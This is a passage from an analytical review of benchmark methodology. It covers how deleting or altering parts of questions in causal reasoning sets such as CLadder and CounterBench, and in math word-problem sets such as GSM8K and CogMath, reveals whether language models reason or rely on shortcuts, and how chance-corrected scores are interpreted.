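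Other correct answers relied on shallow cues. One question, hidden from the model, asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

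Reconstructing a question from its possible answers takes knowledge and inference, though probably not the kind the benchmark's designers had in mind. Researchers have to decide what the benchmark is for before they can say whether this is legitimate and what score to treat as the floor. Inferring the question may be legitimate in a test of whether a model understands chemistry, but not in a test of whether it reads the question.

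### Correcting for guessing

To compare tests with different numbers of answer options, researchers often convert accuracy into a chance-corrected score:

corrected score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where p is the accuracy and k is the number of options. Blind guessing then scores 0 on average, and a perfect paper scores 1.

The formula comes from a model of a test-taker who knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy is p = q + (1 − q)/k, and solving for q gives the corrected score. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulate medical examinations with this model and point out that it leaves out partial knowledge and the elimination of wrong options.

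Examiners have long used an equivalent rule, which deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on a question with k options. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) trace the rule to 1924 and count 20 other ways of scoring such questions. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

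The model that scored 65% on stripped yes-or-no questions has a corrected score of (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50 = 30%. This figure covers the whole set, a fifth of which was still answerable. Replacing 1/k with the floor of 0.60 gives (0.65 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 12.5%. If the model got all the answerable questions right, this is the share of the unanswerable ones that it answered correctly without guessing.

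The formula also fails when a solver has partial knowledge. A solver who can rule out two of four options on every question, and guesses at random between the other two, will be right half the time. The corrected score is 33%, although the solver doesn't know a single answer.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect. The method pools the options of several questions, so that five questions with four options each share a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer can still pick it, but one that had chosen the least implausible of four options may now pick an option that correctly answers a different question. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the "elimination credit".

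Scores below chance need a different interpretation. On one type of intact question in the benchmark that Clarke and colleagues examined, the small model Qwen2.5-3B was right only 15.4% of the time, or −69% after correcting for chance. Something in the questions was reliably leading it to the wrong answer, since reversing its replies would have given a score of 84.6%. A model can therefore depend heavily on a misleading cue and still show no excess over the floor.

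Abstention causes the most trouble on stripped questions, where declining to answer may be the best reply. Suppose a model abstains on half of a yes-or-no set and guesses on the rest. If the grader marks abstentions as wrong, the model's accuracy is 25% and its corrected score is −50%, while a model that guesses every time gets a corrected score of 0. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests a fairer rule on 31 language models. The prompt allows abstention, which scores 0, and a wrong answer on a question with k choices loses 1/(k − 1) of a point, so guessing and abstaining score the same on average. The models differed a good deal in how often they abstained. The GPT models rarely did, while Command-R+, a weaker model with openly available weights, often did. Under the usual scoring, two models with equally little information about the missing number can therefore get different accuracies.

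On a single test where every question has the same number of options and models answer all of them, correcting for guessing never changes the models' ranking, because it rescales every score in the same way. It does make drops in accuracy look larger. A fall from 90% to 70% becomes a fall of 40 points on yes-or-no questions and 27 points on questions with four options, so drops are comparable only when they are measured on the same scale.

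### Why accuracy can fall when the question is still solvable

The determinate argument assumes that deleting a formula only blocks substitution, which is rarely true. A printed formula also indicates which method the examiner has in mind, settles the notation, and gives the solver a way to check a result obtained by other means.

Removing the formula may lower accuracy simply because the problem is harder without it, even if the solver had used the formula only for substitution. A solver who understands the newsvendor problem might still substitute when the formula is given, as an engineer would, and get 98% of such questions right. Without the formula, the solver has to weigh the gain from one more unit against the loss, write down the condition for the best order, and solve it. If that takes five steps, each with a 95% chance of success, accuracy will be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The earlier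 score depended on substitution, but the solver can also answer more than three-quarters of the questions without it. On determinate items, the accuracy that remains is usually more informative than the drop. For example, a model that falls from 20% to 15% loses much less accuracy than this solver but is much worse at the task.

Another possible explanation is that the smaller model remembers fewer formulas. Ran and colleagues say that their stripped problems test "knowledge the textbook phrasing had handed over". A researcher can check by asking the model for the formula alone. If it can't produce the formula, the failure is at least partly one of memory. If it can, but doesn't use the formula when solving the problem, the difficulty is recognizing that the formula applies.

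When accuracy doesn't fall, the model can either supply the missing formula or do without it. This is evidence that the model reasons, but it could still be substituting into a formula from memory.

An average can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems both before and after the deletion may fail 15 that it solved before and make up for them with 15 new ones. Gains are possible because a printed formula can mislead a model, which may be why GPT-4's newsvendor orders got worse when the prompt included the solution. Researchers should compare each problem with its own stripped version and report both the losses and the gains.

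### Whether the model answers intact questions in the same way

Above-floor accuracy on indeterminate items shows how a model handles incomplete questions, but benchmark scores come from complete ones. Concluding that the model also used a shortcut to get its benchmark score requires assuming that it uses the same method in both cases, and it may not. For example, a buyer who has to choose an order quantity without knowing the demand range may write 225 because that is the answer in the textbook, but may work the problem out properly when given the range.

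The prompt can encourage this kind of switching. In the 2025 tests without questions, Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary" to choose an option. A model that looks for the odd one out is following those instructions, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it does when it can read the question.

The objection is older than today's language models. For the partial-input baselines of 2018, researchers mostly trained separate models on partial inputs. Such a baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model trained on complete inputs uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with training a person on examples without the context. The person would have to learn to cheat, but might have learned to do the task properly from the full examples.

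Srikanth and Rudinger tested the idea with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the Stanford inference data and a related dataset. A copy trained only on the hypotheses labelled 70% of the Stanford pairs correctly, and a copy trained on both sentences labelled 91% correctly. They then picked examples that either the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-based classifier had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed.

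In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa mostly didn't depend on this shortcut, although it was available. It got the new label right more than 70% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% of the time for the eighth, from neutral to entailment.

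In a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that the answer varies with the data. They replaced the premise with one from a random other example, which almost always makes the two sentences unrelated, and counted how often the model changed its answer. They chose this over deleting part of the input because a model that has always seen two sentences may behave strangely when it sees one.

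On RTE, a small inference dataset, trained models changed at least 97% of their answers. On MNLI, a much larger one, they changed 47% to 82%, so they often kept answers that no longer had any support. The reading comprehension results show how little a partial-input baseline can reveal. Models that saw only one part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, but models trained on complete inputs changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap.

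Two further results from Elazar and colleagues show why accuracy alone can't reveal how a model uses its input. After they gave T5-large extra training on swapped pairs from MNLI, its accuracy stayed at 89.3%, but the share of answers it changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. The model had reached the same score by using the input in two different ways. When they put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MNLI rose, but the share of answers it changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%. The way a model reaches its answers can evidently depend on the prompt as well as on the model, so it is risky to assume that deleting part of a prompt leaves that process unchanged.

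If a model's accuracy falls to chance when inputs are deleted, that also doesn't show that the model was reasoning when it had them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with datasets built for the purpose. In one, each sentence of a pair contains a hidden code word. Neither word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. A model could use the code to get every label right without understanding the text, but only if it saw both sentences.

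They found a milder case in real data. On the Stanford inference pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. A model that also saw the last noun of the premise scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. A human reader cannot tell from a word such as "camera" whether a boy is crying, but the word was enough for the model to match the example to similar ones in the training data.

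The numbers in a prompt can give away the answer. Clarke and colleagues examined questions about whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. In many of them, comparing the first two stated probabilities gives the right answer almost every time, whatever the causal structure. A model that relies on this comparison will fail when the probabilities are removed, just as a careful reasoner would.

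Suppose a model scores 95% on intact questions and 65% on stripped ones. Unless the deletion itself confused it, the model needs the numbers for at least 30% of the questions. The test is much less informative about the other 65%. Some of those answers are lucky guesses, and on the rest the model may ignore the numbers or use them whenever they are present. High accuracy on stripped questions shows that a high benchmark score is possible without the numbers, but another experiment is needed to show that a particular model got its score that way.

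### Changing an input and seeing whether the answer follows

That experiment can use complete questions, so the model has no reason to guess. The researcher changes one input and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The newsvendor problem illustrates the answers that different methods would give if the solver used the same method throughout. The answer to the original question is 225.

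| Method | Demand range deleted | Printed formula deleted | Cost raised from 3 to 4 francs | Leftovers refunded at 2 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the situation | No number, or a guess | 225 | 200 | 270 |
| Substituting into the printed formula | No number, or a guess | No number, or a guess | 200 | 225 (wrong) |
| Substituting into the same formula from memory | No number, or a guess | 225 | 200 | 225 (wrong) |
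| Recalling the published answer | 225 | 225 | 225 (wrong) | 225 (wrong) |

Deleting the range and raising the cost both reveal when a solver is recalling an answer, but neither distinguishes analysis from substitution into a formula. Adding the refund does, because the short formula no longer applies but the question still contains everything needed to answer it. However, a solver who remembers the longer formula, which includes a term for the value of leftovers, will also answer 270, so the best changes are ones that no standard formula covers.

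Ran and colleagues' experiments include both kinds of change. When they changed only the numbers in their problems, no model's accuracy changed significantly, so recalled answers can't explain much of the scores. An advantage from recall of less than about two points could have gone unnoticed, though. They also tested the models on traps, where the usual method fails. To exclude problems a model couldn't do in the first place, they counted only traps whose original problem that model had solved. The weakest model failed 36% of these traps and the strongest failed 3%. In one trap, which pushes an approximation beyond its valid range, seven of the nine model configurations gave the exact wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

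If a model gives the same wrong answer that a particular method would produce, that is much better evidence that it used the method than a lower score would be, because few other mistakes would produce the same number. However, the 3% figure may make the models look better than they are, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the traps and was also one of the models tested, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it.

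The inference experiments have a similar design and show another limit. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only checks whether two sentences share words would do very well when someone swaps in a random premise, since random sentences share few words. If a model's answer follows a change in the input, the model is using the changed input somehow. To test whether it uses the input correctly, researchers need changes for which the right method and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

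### How far the conclusion reaches

All of these tests concern how a model reached its score on one set of questions with one prompt. Clarke and colleagues mostly keep within these limits when they conclude that a high score on one benchmark isn't reliable evidence of causal reasoning. Showing that language models can't reason about causes would require evidence from many tasks on which shortcuts had been ruled out.

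General verdicts are also hard to reconcile with what AI systems have done elsewhere. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library of mathematics, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody had found a proof since 1859, so no stored answer or standard formula could have supplied one. A stripping test could still show that a model from the same family answers newsvendor questions by substitution, but that finding would apply only to newsvendor questions.

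## Causal questions with the probabilities removed

CLadder is one of the most widely used tests of whether language models can reason about cause and effect. It is a program that writes yes-or-no questions and calculates their answers. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) published it with a main set of 10,112 questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each question begins by describing a small imaginary world and what affects what in it. This description amounts to a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Most questions then give some probabilities, and all end with the question itself.

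The questions have three levels, or rungs, which *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debate between two models, illustrates with coffee. Questions on the first rung are about which things occur together, for example whether students who drink more coffee have higher test scores. Those on the second are about the effect of an action, such as making students drink coffee before an exam. Those on the third are about a past that did not happen, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have scored lower without it.

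### A question worked by formula

One second-rung question is whether a college degree decreases the chance of a high salary. In the question's hypothetical world, education affects salary, living near a college affects education, and unobserved factors affect both education and salary. Of the people living far from a college, 35% have a high salary and 40% have a degree. Of those living close to one, 53% have a high salary and 73% have a degree.

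The unobserved factors are confounders, meaning that they affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. If they include rich parents, for example, graduates could earn more than other people even if degrees made no difference. Comparing graduates with non-graduates would therefore be misleading, and the prompt doesn't give those figures anyway. But in this world, living near a college can affect salary only through education. People who live close are 18 points more likely to have a high salary and 33 points more likely to have a degree, so the effect of a degree is

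(0.53 − 0.35) / (0.73 − 0.40) ≈ 0.55.

This is the average treatment effect, the average change in the outcome if everyone got the treatment (here, a degree) compared with nobody getting it. It is positive, so the answer is "no". The ratio equals the average effect only under a further assumption, such as that a degree adds the same amount to everyone's chances, and the prompt doesn't state one. The question has a closed-form shortcut, because a solver that recognises the type of graph can calculate the answer by putting the stated numbers into a fixed formula.

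If a prompt gives figures for the confounder, the solver can adjust for it directly. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases. Among mild cases, 90% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recover. Among severe cases, the figures are 40% and 30%. If 80% of treated patients are severe cases and 80% of untreated patients are mild ones, then only 50% of all treated patients recover, compared with 70% of all untreated patients. The drug looks harmful although it helps both groups. To correct for this, the solver weights the groups by their shares of all patients, which are equal if half of the patients took the drug:

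- with the drug: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65
- without the drug: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55

The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 10 points. If doctors had given it out at random, there would be no confounding, and the solver could compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients.

### What Clarke and colleagues did and concluded

Clarke and colleagues used the program to write 9,866 new questions, which models could hardly have memorised, and deleted parts of them. Deleting the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the overall accuracy of five frontier models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting the first probability, the second or all of them lowered it more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

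Other experiments looked for patterns that a model could use instead of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on simple features of the text. These included its length, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether the text contained phrases such as "more likely". The classifier correctly answered 86.8% of questions that were not in its training data.

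Clarke and colleagues also trained four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before this training, above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions with answers, and above 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. The researchers consider this a sign that both were learning something superficial.

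Commercial models may have had similar training by accident. More than 20 other evaluations have used CLadder data, and many public repositories contain copies. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. New questions prevent a model from reciting remembered answers, but a model trained on old questions could still have learned the patterns the program follows.

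They conclude from all this, and from the single-word deletions that could reverse GPT-5.2's answers, that a high score on CLadder "does not reliably imply" formal causal reasoning, and that exposure to CLadder data and "superficial pattern learning seems much more likely". The random forest alone largely establishes the first conclusion, which is only about what can be inferred from a score. The second requires more evidence because it is about how the models actually got their scores.

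### How much of the excess remains above the floor

The small effect of deleting the graph is weak evidence for either conclusion, because solvers can often infer the graph from the remaining text. The college question gives exactly the four probabilities the formula needs, broken down by distance from a college, which would be strange unless distance was meant to be the starting point. A solver who knows the method could recognise it from these numbers, and general knowledge would suggest that a high salary at 40 doesn't cause a degree at 22. Clarke and colleagues are right that the answer no longer follows strictly, since other graphs could produce the same numbers. But a competent solver who assumed the examiner had supplied relevant figures would lose little accuracy.

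Deleting one probability can leave nearly as much information about the answer as before. Suppose the drug question lists the recovery rates of all four groups, and a researcher deletes the rate for untreated mild cases. The drug still raises recovery from 30% to 40% among severe cases, so the best guess is that it helps overall. The questions come close to being indeterminate only when all the probabilities are deleted, and even then some of them still have a definite answer.

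Two types of question in the new set don't depend on probabilities. In the 960 deterministic counterfactuals, the prompt states rules. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the question is whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown the candle out. The 432 collider-bias questions concern two causes that share an effect. For example, talent and good looks might both make people famous, so the two could be correlated among famous people even if neither affects the other. Clarke and colleagues' own analysis of the program shows that the program's answer to these questions depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect", and not on the correlation given in the prompt.

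Together these are 1,392 questions, or 14.1% of the set. If a perfect reasoner got all of them right and guessed on the rest, the floor would be

0.141 × 1 + 0.859 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57.

The models scored between 61% and 71%, so 4 to 14 points of their original lead of 11 to 21 points remain. Adding the 74 questions that ask which variables to adjust for, and whose answers depend on the graph, raises the floor by less than half a point.

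The floor could be even higher. If the graph shows no route from the treatment to the outcome, the effect is zero regardless of the probabilities. In Jin and colleagues' main set, 474 questions use the same graph as the collider-bias questions but belong to other types. If the new set has a similar share of these questions and all of them can be answered from the graph, the floor rises by about two points.

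Another 1,200 of the new questions are about "explaining away". If a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm has rung, then learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A solver who knows this usual pattern might guess right on perhaps 80% of such questions without any numbers, which would raise the floor by nearly four more points. With both allowances, the floor would be about 63%. The excess would then disappear at the bottom of the range and be about 8 points at the top.

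The floor could also be lower, depending on what Clarke and colleagues deleted. They treat one field of CLadder's data, the information given before the question, as the probabilities. In the candle question, that field also contains the rule about wax and darkness. If they emptied the field for every question, the deterministic counterfactuals lost their rules too, and only the collider-bias questions could still be answered with certainty. The floor would then be about 52%.

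A model may gain less from the answerable questions than the floor allows. On intact questions, GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode got 62.2% of the deterministic counterfactuals and 50.7% of the collider-bias questions right. If its accuracy on these types stayed the same after the deletion, they would raise its overall score only about 1 point above chance. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got about 94% of each type right, which would raise its score by about 6 points. Some of the excess therefore probably comes from elsewhere, and the accuracy on each type after deletion is more informative than the total.

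World knowledge is one possible source of the excess, since a model could answer "yes" when asked whether smoking raises the chance of cancer, whatever the prompt says. But CLadder's published commonsense set has equal numbers of "easy" questions, whose effects are mostly in the expected direction, and "hard" ones, whose effects are mostly counterintuitive. If the new questions have the same mix, world knowledge misleads a model about as often as it helps. Researchers could check by deleting the probabilities from the version of CLadder that uses made-up words for every variable. If the excess persisted there, it would have to come from the wording, the graph or fixed answers.

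### Comparing two probabilities can be the right method

Comparing the first two probabilities answers nearly all the questions about average treatment effects. This is Clarke and colleagues' clearest example of a pattern, and they call it a shortcut that needs no causal reasoning.

When there is no confounding, though, the difference between the two observed rates is the effect. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for this from causal inference. The solver removes every arrow that leaves the treatment and checks whether any remaining path could make the treatment and the outcome vary together. A question passes if no path could. Of the questions on average treatment effects that the researchers randomly generated for training models, 73.5% passed before they deliberately reduced the share.

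In CLadder's main set, 2,370 questions of all types use chain or mediation graphs, in which nothing affects the treatment, so a plain comparison is valid. Another 2,844 use graphs that by design have a confounder. The comparison can still give the right answer in those, but for a less general reason. In the college question, the first two probabilities, 35% and 53%, correctly suggest an increase, although they compare people by whether they live near a college, not by whether they have a degree. The answer is correct because people who live near a college are more likely to have a degree. If they were less likely to have one, the denominator of the ratio would be negative and the comparison would give the wrong answer.

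The comparison is thus a justified formula in some questions and closer to a surface cue in others. A high score from it shows mainly that CLadder contains too few questions on which the formula and the cue give different answers. According to Clarke and colleagues, Pacchiardi, Tesic and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for simple features of language that predict the answers to many benchmarks, and found CLadder among the least vulnerable. The apparent disagreement may arise because features of language alone could easily miss a pattern in the relative size of two numbers.

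### Whether models use these patterns on intact questions

A model may switch methods when information is missing, so Clarke and colleagues' results on intact questions are better evidence of how it got its score. On some question types, a model that follows the patterns should score differently from one that reasons properly.

| Question type | Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
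|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 1,200 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 1,200 | 93.8% | 74.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Collider bias | 432 | 100.0% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 960 | 48.6% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 9,866 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% |

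Collider-bias questions have the simplest pattern, because their answer depends only on the wording. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns from its training data should have picked this one up easily, yet GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 58.6%. On questions about effects among the treated, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer almost every time, and the random forest scored 99.0%. Both reasoning models in the table scored 88.6%, so their answers to at least a tenth of these questions did not follow the pattern.

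They may even have been right to do so. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems in eight, such as missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. A classifier trained on CLadder's answers can learn to reproduce its mistakes, while a careful solver would lose marks on those questions. It is unknown whether these problems explain the missing tenth, but researchers could find out by reading the questions that all the reasoning models get "wrong".

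On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the reasoning models got about nine in ten right, so they weren't relying on the random forest's features. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.2% on CLadder's easy questions and 94.5% on the hard ones. The same stories mostly have the opposite effects in the hard questions, so a model that simply associated each story with an answer could not do this well on both.

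Models don't need exposure to CLadder to score high on average treatment effect questions either. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of four models chosen because they had probably never seen the benchmark, answered 97.3% of these questions correctly before any extra training. Comparing two rates is an obvious approach, and a model can learn it from any statistics textbook.

The sensitivity to single words probably applies to models answering without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues measured it on questions about the overall probability of an outcome, including one that GPT-5.2 got right only 8% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of such questions right, so an 8% success rate on one of them would be very unusual.

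For reasoning models, these results count against the second conclusion, but they don't establish that these models reason causally. A model could also get these scores by formula substitution, or by using patterns that the random forest's features don't capture. The four open models reached 94% after training that rewarded only the one-word answer, with no written calculation.

### The transfer to CounterBench

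If models reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions by Chen and colleagues, half of which have the answer yes. The questions use made-up words and state rules in place of probabilities. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues concluded that success on CLadder does not generalise.

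In one CounterBench question, Nuv causes Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which leads through another step to Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb and Wrox. A quick reader might wrongly answer "no" because removing a cause seems to remove its effects. A model that always answered "no" would score exactly 50%.

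Chen and colleagues also saw this kind of behaviour. Under a standard prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, and GPT-4o scored 52.8% overall. A prompt that guided GPT-4o through the steps of causal inference raised its score to 75.8%. A more detailed prompt with worked examples and a final check raised it to 89.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.8% with the same prompt. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so their results for models without reasoning are close to what Chen and colleagues had already found under similar conditions. These results provide little evidence of what the models can do when they write out the steps.

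The results with reasoning are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% on CounterBench but 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are the same kind of puzzle. Faulty labels seem an unlikely cause, because two doctoral students averaged 97.75% accuracy on 200 CounterBench questions, and no prompt could have raised models to 90% if the labels were random. However, Dai and colleagues class CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. For instance, "X causes Y" may or may not mean that Y never happens without X, and a strong model might consistently choose a different reading from the one used for the labels. The prompt or the way answers were extracted could also be at fault.

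A comparison with Dai and colleagues' results supports an explanation along these lines. In their tests, OLMo-3-7B scored 58.2% on CounterBench and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 68.3%, while Clarke and colleagues report 50.4% for both, so something about the procedure clearly matters. Reading a few dozen of GPT-5.5's responses would probably show what it was.

The random forest's success doesn't show that CLadder's patterns are useful for reasoning either. CounterBench's questions consist of rules, so the classifier must have relied mainly on their length and on words such as "or" and "instead of". It scored 79.1%, which means that CounterBench has surface cues of its own. Oddly, it scored only 48.6% on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench's. The open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on 4,000 CLadder questions also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59.2%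 and 71.5%, so some of what they learned was not specific to CLadder.

### Changing the questions instead of deleting from them

Two other groups altered CLadder's questions without removing anything needed to answer them. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced variable names with symbols, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, which leaves the right answer unchanged. On questions about average treatment effects, the accuracy of five small models limited to one-word answers fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Accuracy barely changed when the replaced names were made-up words. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on familiar names instead of causal structure.

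The change in score varied by story, from a loss of 21.3 points for vaccines to a gain of 8.8 points for water, which fits their explanation. But familiar words may also just make a list of conditional probabilities easier to follow, and made-up words would help no more than symbols do. Names seem to matter much less for a strong model with time to reason. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on CLadder's made-up-word version, about the same as on the other versions.

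In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in 8,305 CLadder questions. They translated each question into computer code, added a sentence such as "suppose the probability is 25% instead", and ran the code to get the new answer. The best model in each of the three families they tested lost about 20 points. Xu and colleagues see such losses as a sign that models partly rely on recall.

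Their examples suggest that the added sentence may also have confused the models, which had to answer "yes" or "no" with no room to calculate. In one, a husband and wife can each set an alarm clock, and the question is whether the husband has a positive effect on the alarm apart from his influence on his wife. The added sentence raises from 8% to 25% the chance that the alarm rings when neither sets it. This reduces the husband's direct effect from 0.32 to 0.28, which remains positive, so the answer is still "yes". In another, about his effect through his wife, the answer stays "no". A model that ignored the added sentence would get both right, so if many of the changed questions are like these, confusion must account for part of the loss.

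Changes that reverse the answer would be more informative, especially if comparing two probabilities then gives the wrong answer. The drug example has this form, because the drug looks harmful from the overall recovery rates of 50% and 70%, but the adjusted rates show a benefit.

Dai and colleagues come close to such a test with their own questions, which ask for the size of an effect. On average treatment effects, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 48.6% of the time when subtracting one observed rate from another was valid, and 17.8% when it was not. Questions where subtraction is invalid usually also take more calculation, so the gap of about 31 points isn't all due to choosing the wrong method. Counting how often the model's wrong answer equals the plain difference between the two rates would show how much of the gap comes from that choice.

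## Mathematics problems with a needed condition removed

A model can answer yes-or-no questions like CLadder's correctly by luck. Most mathematics word problems ask for a number, and when a needed condition is removed, a model will rarely reach the original answer by blind guessing. If it gives a different number, that number often helps show what the model did.

### Four responses to an incomplete problem

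Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) present *CogMath*, a set of nine tests built on existing mathematics benchmarks. They illustrate their method with this problem: Ali has $21, and Leila gives him half of her $100. How much does he have now? The answer is $71.

Suppose a researcher changes "$21" to "some money". The problem is now indeterminate, and a model can respond in four ways.

| Response | Example | What it suggests |
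|---|---|---|
| Giving the original answer | "$71" | Recall, because nothing in the text leads to 21 |
| Stating an assumption | "$50, assuming Ali started with nothing" | The model noticed the gap but still gave a number |
| Calculating from what is left | "$50" | The model used the available numbers without checking that they were enough |
| Abstaining | "That depends on how much Ali had" | The model noticed the gap and took it as a reason not to answer |

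A model's giving the original answer is good evidence of recall only if the deleted condition is hard to guess. If the researcher had kept the $21 and changed "half of her $100" to "some of her $100", a model might say $71 just because half is a natural guess. An answer of "$50" with no explanation is also ambiguous, since the model may have assumed that Ali started with nothing.

Researchers score these responses differently. In *CogMath*, Liu and colleagues count any reply except $71 as a pass. Fan and colleagues accept only abstention, while Strohmaier and colleagues also accept stated assumptions. A model that always calculates from the remaining information would therefore get full marks in *CogMath* and none in the other two studies. Tong and colleagues use five categories, but they count both an unexplained $71 and an unexplained $50 as silent hallucination, so their scores can't distinguish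 recall from calculation.

### How often models give the original answer

In *CogMath*, one copy of GPT-4 deletes a condition from a problem and another checks the result. If the check fails, the first copy tries again, up to ten times. The problems come from GSM8K, from MATH (a set of competition problems for secondary schools) and from Chinese exercise books. For three models, Liu and colleagues give separate scores for the missing-condition test:

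| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, condition missing | MATH, intact | MATH, condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% | 65.7% | 75.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 72.8% | 48.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 92.2% | 98.5% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The intact scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other two columns are percentages of replies that differed from the original answer. So GPT-4 gave the original answer to 34.3% of the incomplete GSM8K problems and 40.4% of the incomplete MATH problems.

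Some of these answers probably come from recall, but the scores are a poor measure of recall. A weak model passes easily because any wrong number counts, which is one reason GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. The scores also depend on the prompt. When the researchers added one worked example, GPT-4's pass rate on GSM8K rose to 75.4% and Gemini-1.5's fell to 85.9%.

One of the paper's examples shows how lenient the rule is. Gloria is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the heels cost $99 and the boots $104. The stripped version leaves out the $5 difference. A model that answered $99 would pass, even though it treated an unsolvable problem as solvable.

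The paper is better known for GPT-4's fall from 95.4% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The lower figure is the share of problems on which GPT-4 passed all nine tests, only one of which removes a needed condition. The others include rewording the problem, shuffling its words, changing its numbers, redefining a concept (such as saying that "half" means one-third) and working backwards from the answer. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and similar falls that benchmarks overestimate models' mathematical abilities by 30% to 40%.

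Requiring nine passes lowers the score of even a very reliable solver. If a solver passes each test 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all nine on

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of the problems. Failures that fall on the same problems would make the drop smaller, but some drop is inevitable. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell even further on MATH, from 98.2% to 44.8%, and its main weakness was the test that redefines a concept. Such a fall can't tell anyone how the model handles missing information.

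The published figures are also not fully consistent. GPT-4 passed the missing-condition test on 65.7% of GSM8K problems but reportedly passed every test on 67.1%. Problems can skip a test if the agents fail to write a usable version for it, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

### Removing the question

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) kept all the conditions of the GSM8K problems and deleted the final sentence, which usually contains the question. The replies of the 13 models they tested still matched the original answer on 20% to 37% of the problems. OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 35.2%, GPT-4o from 96.3% to 36.6%, and the small model Gemma-2-2B from 63.5% to 20.2%.

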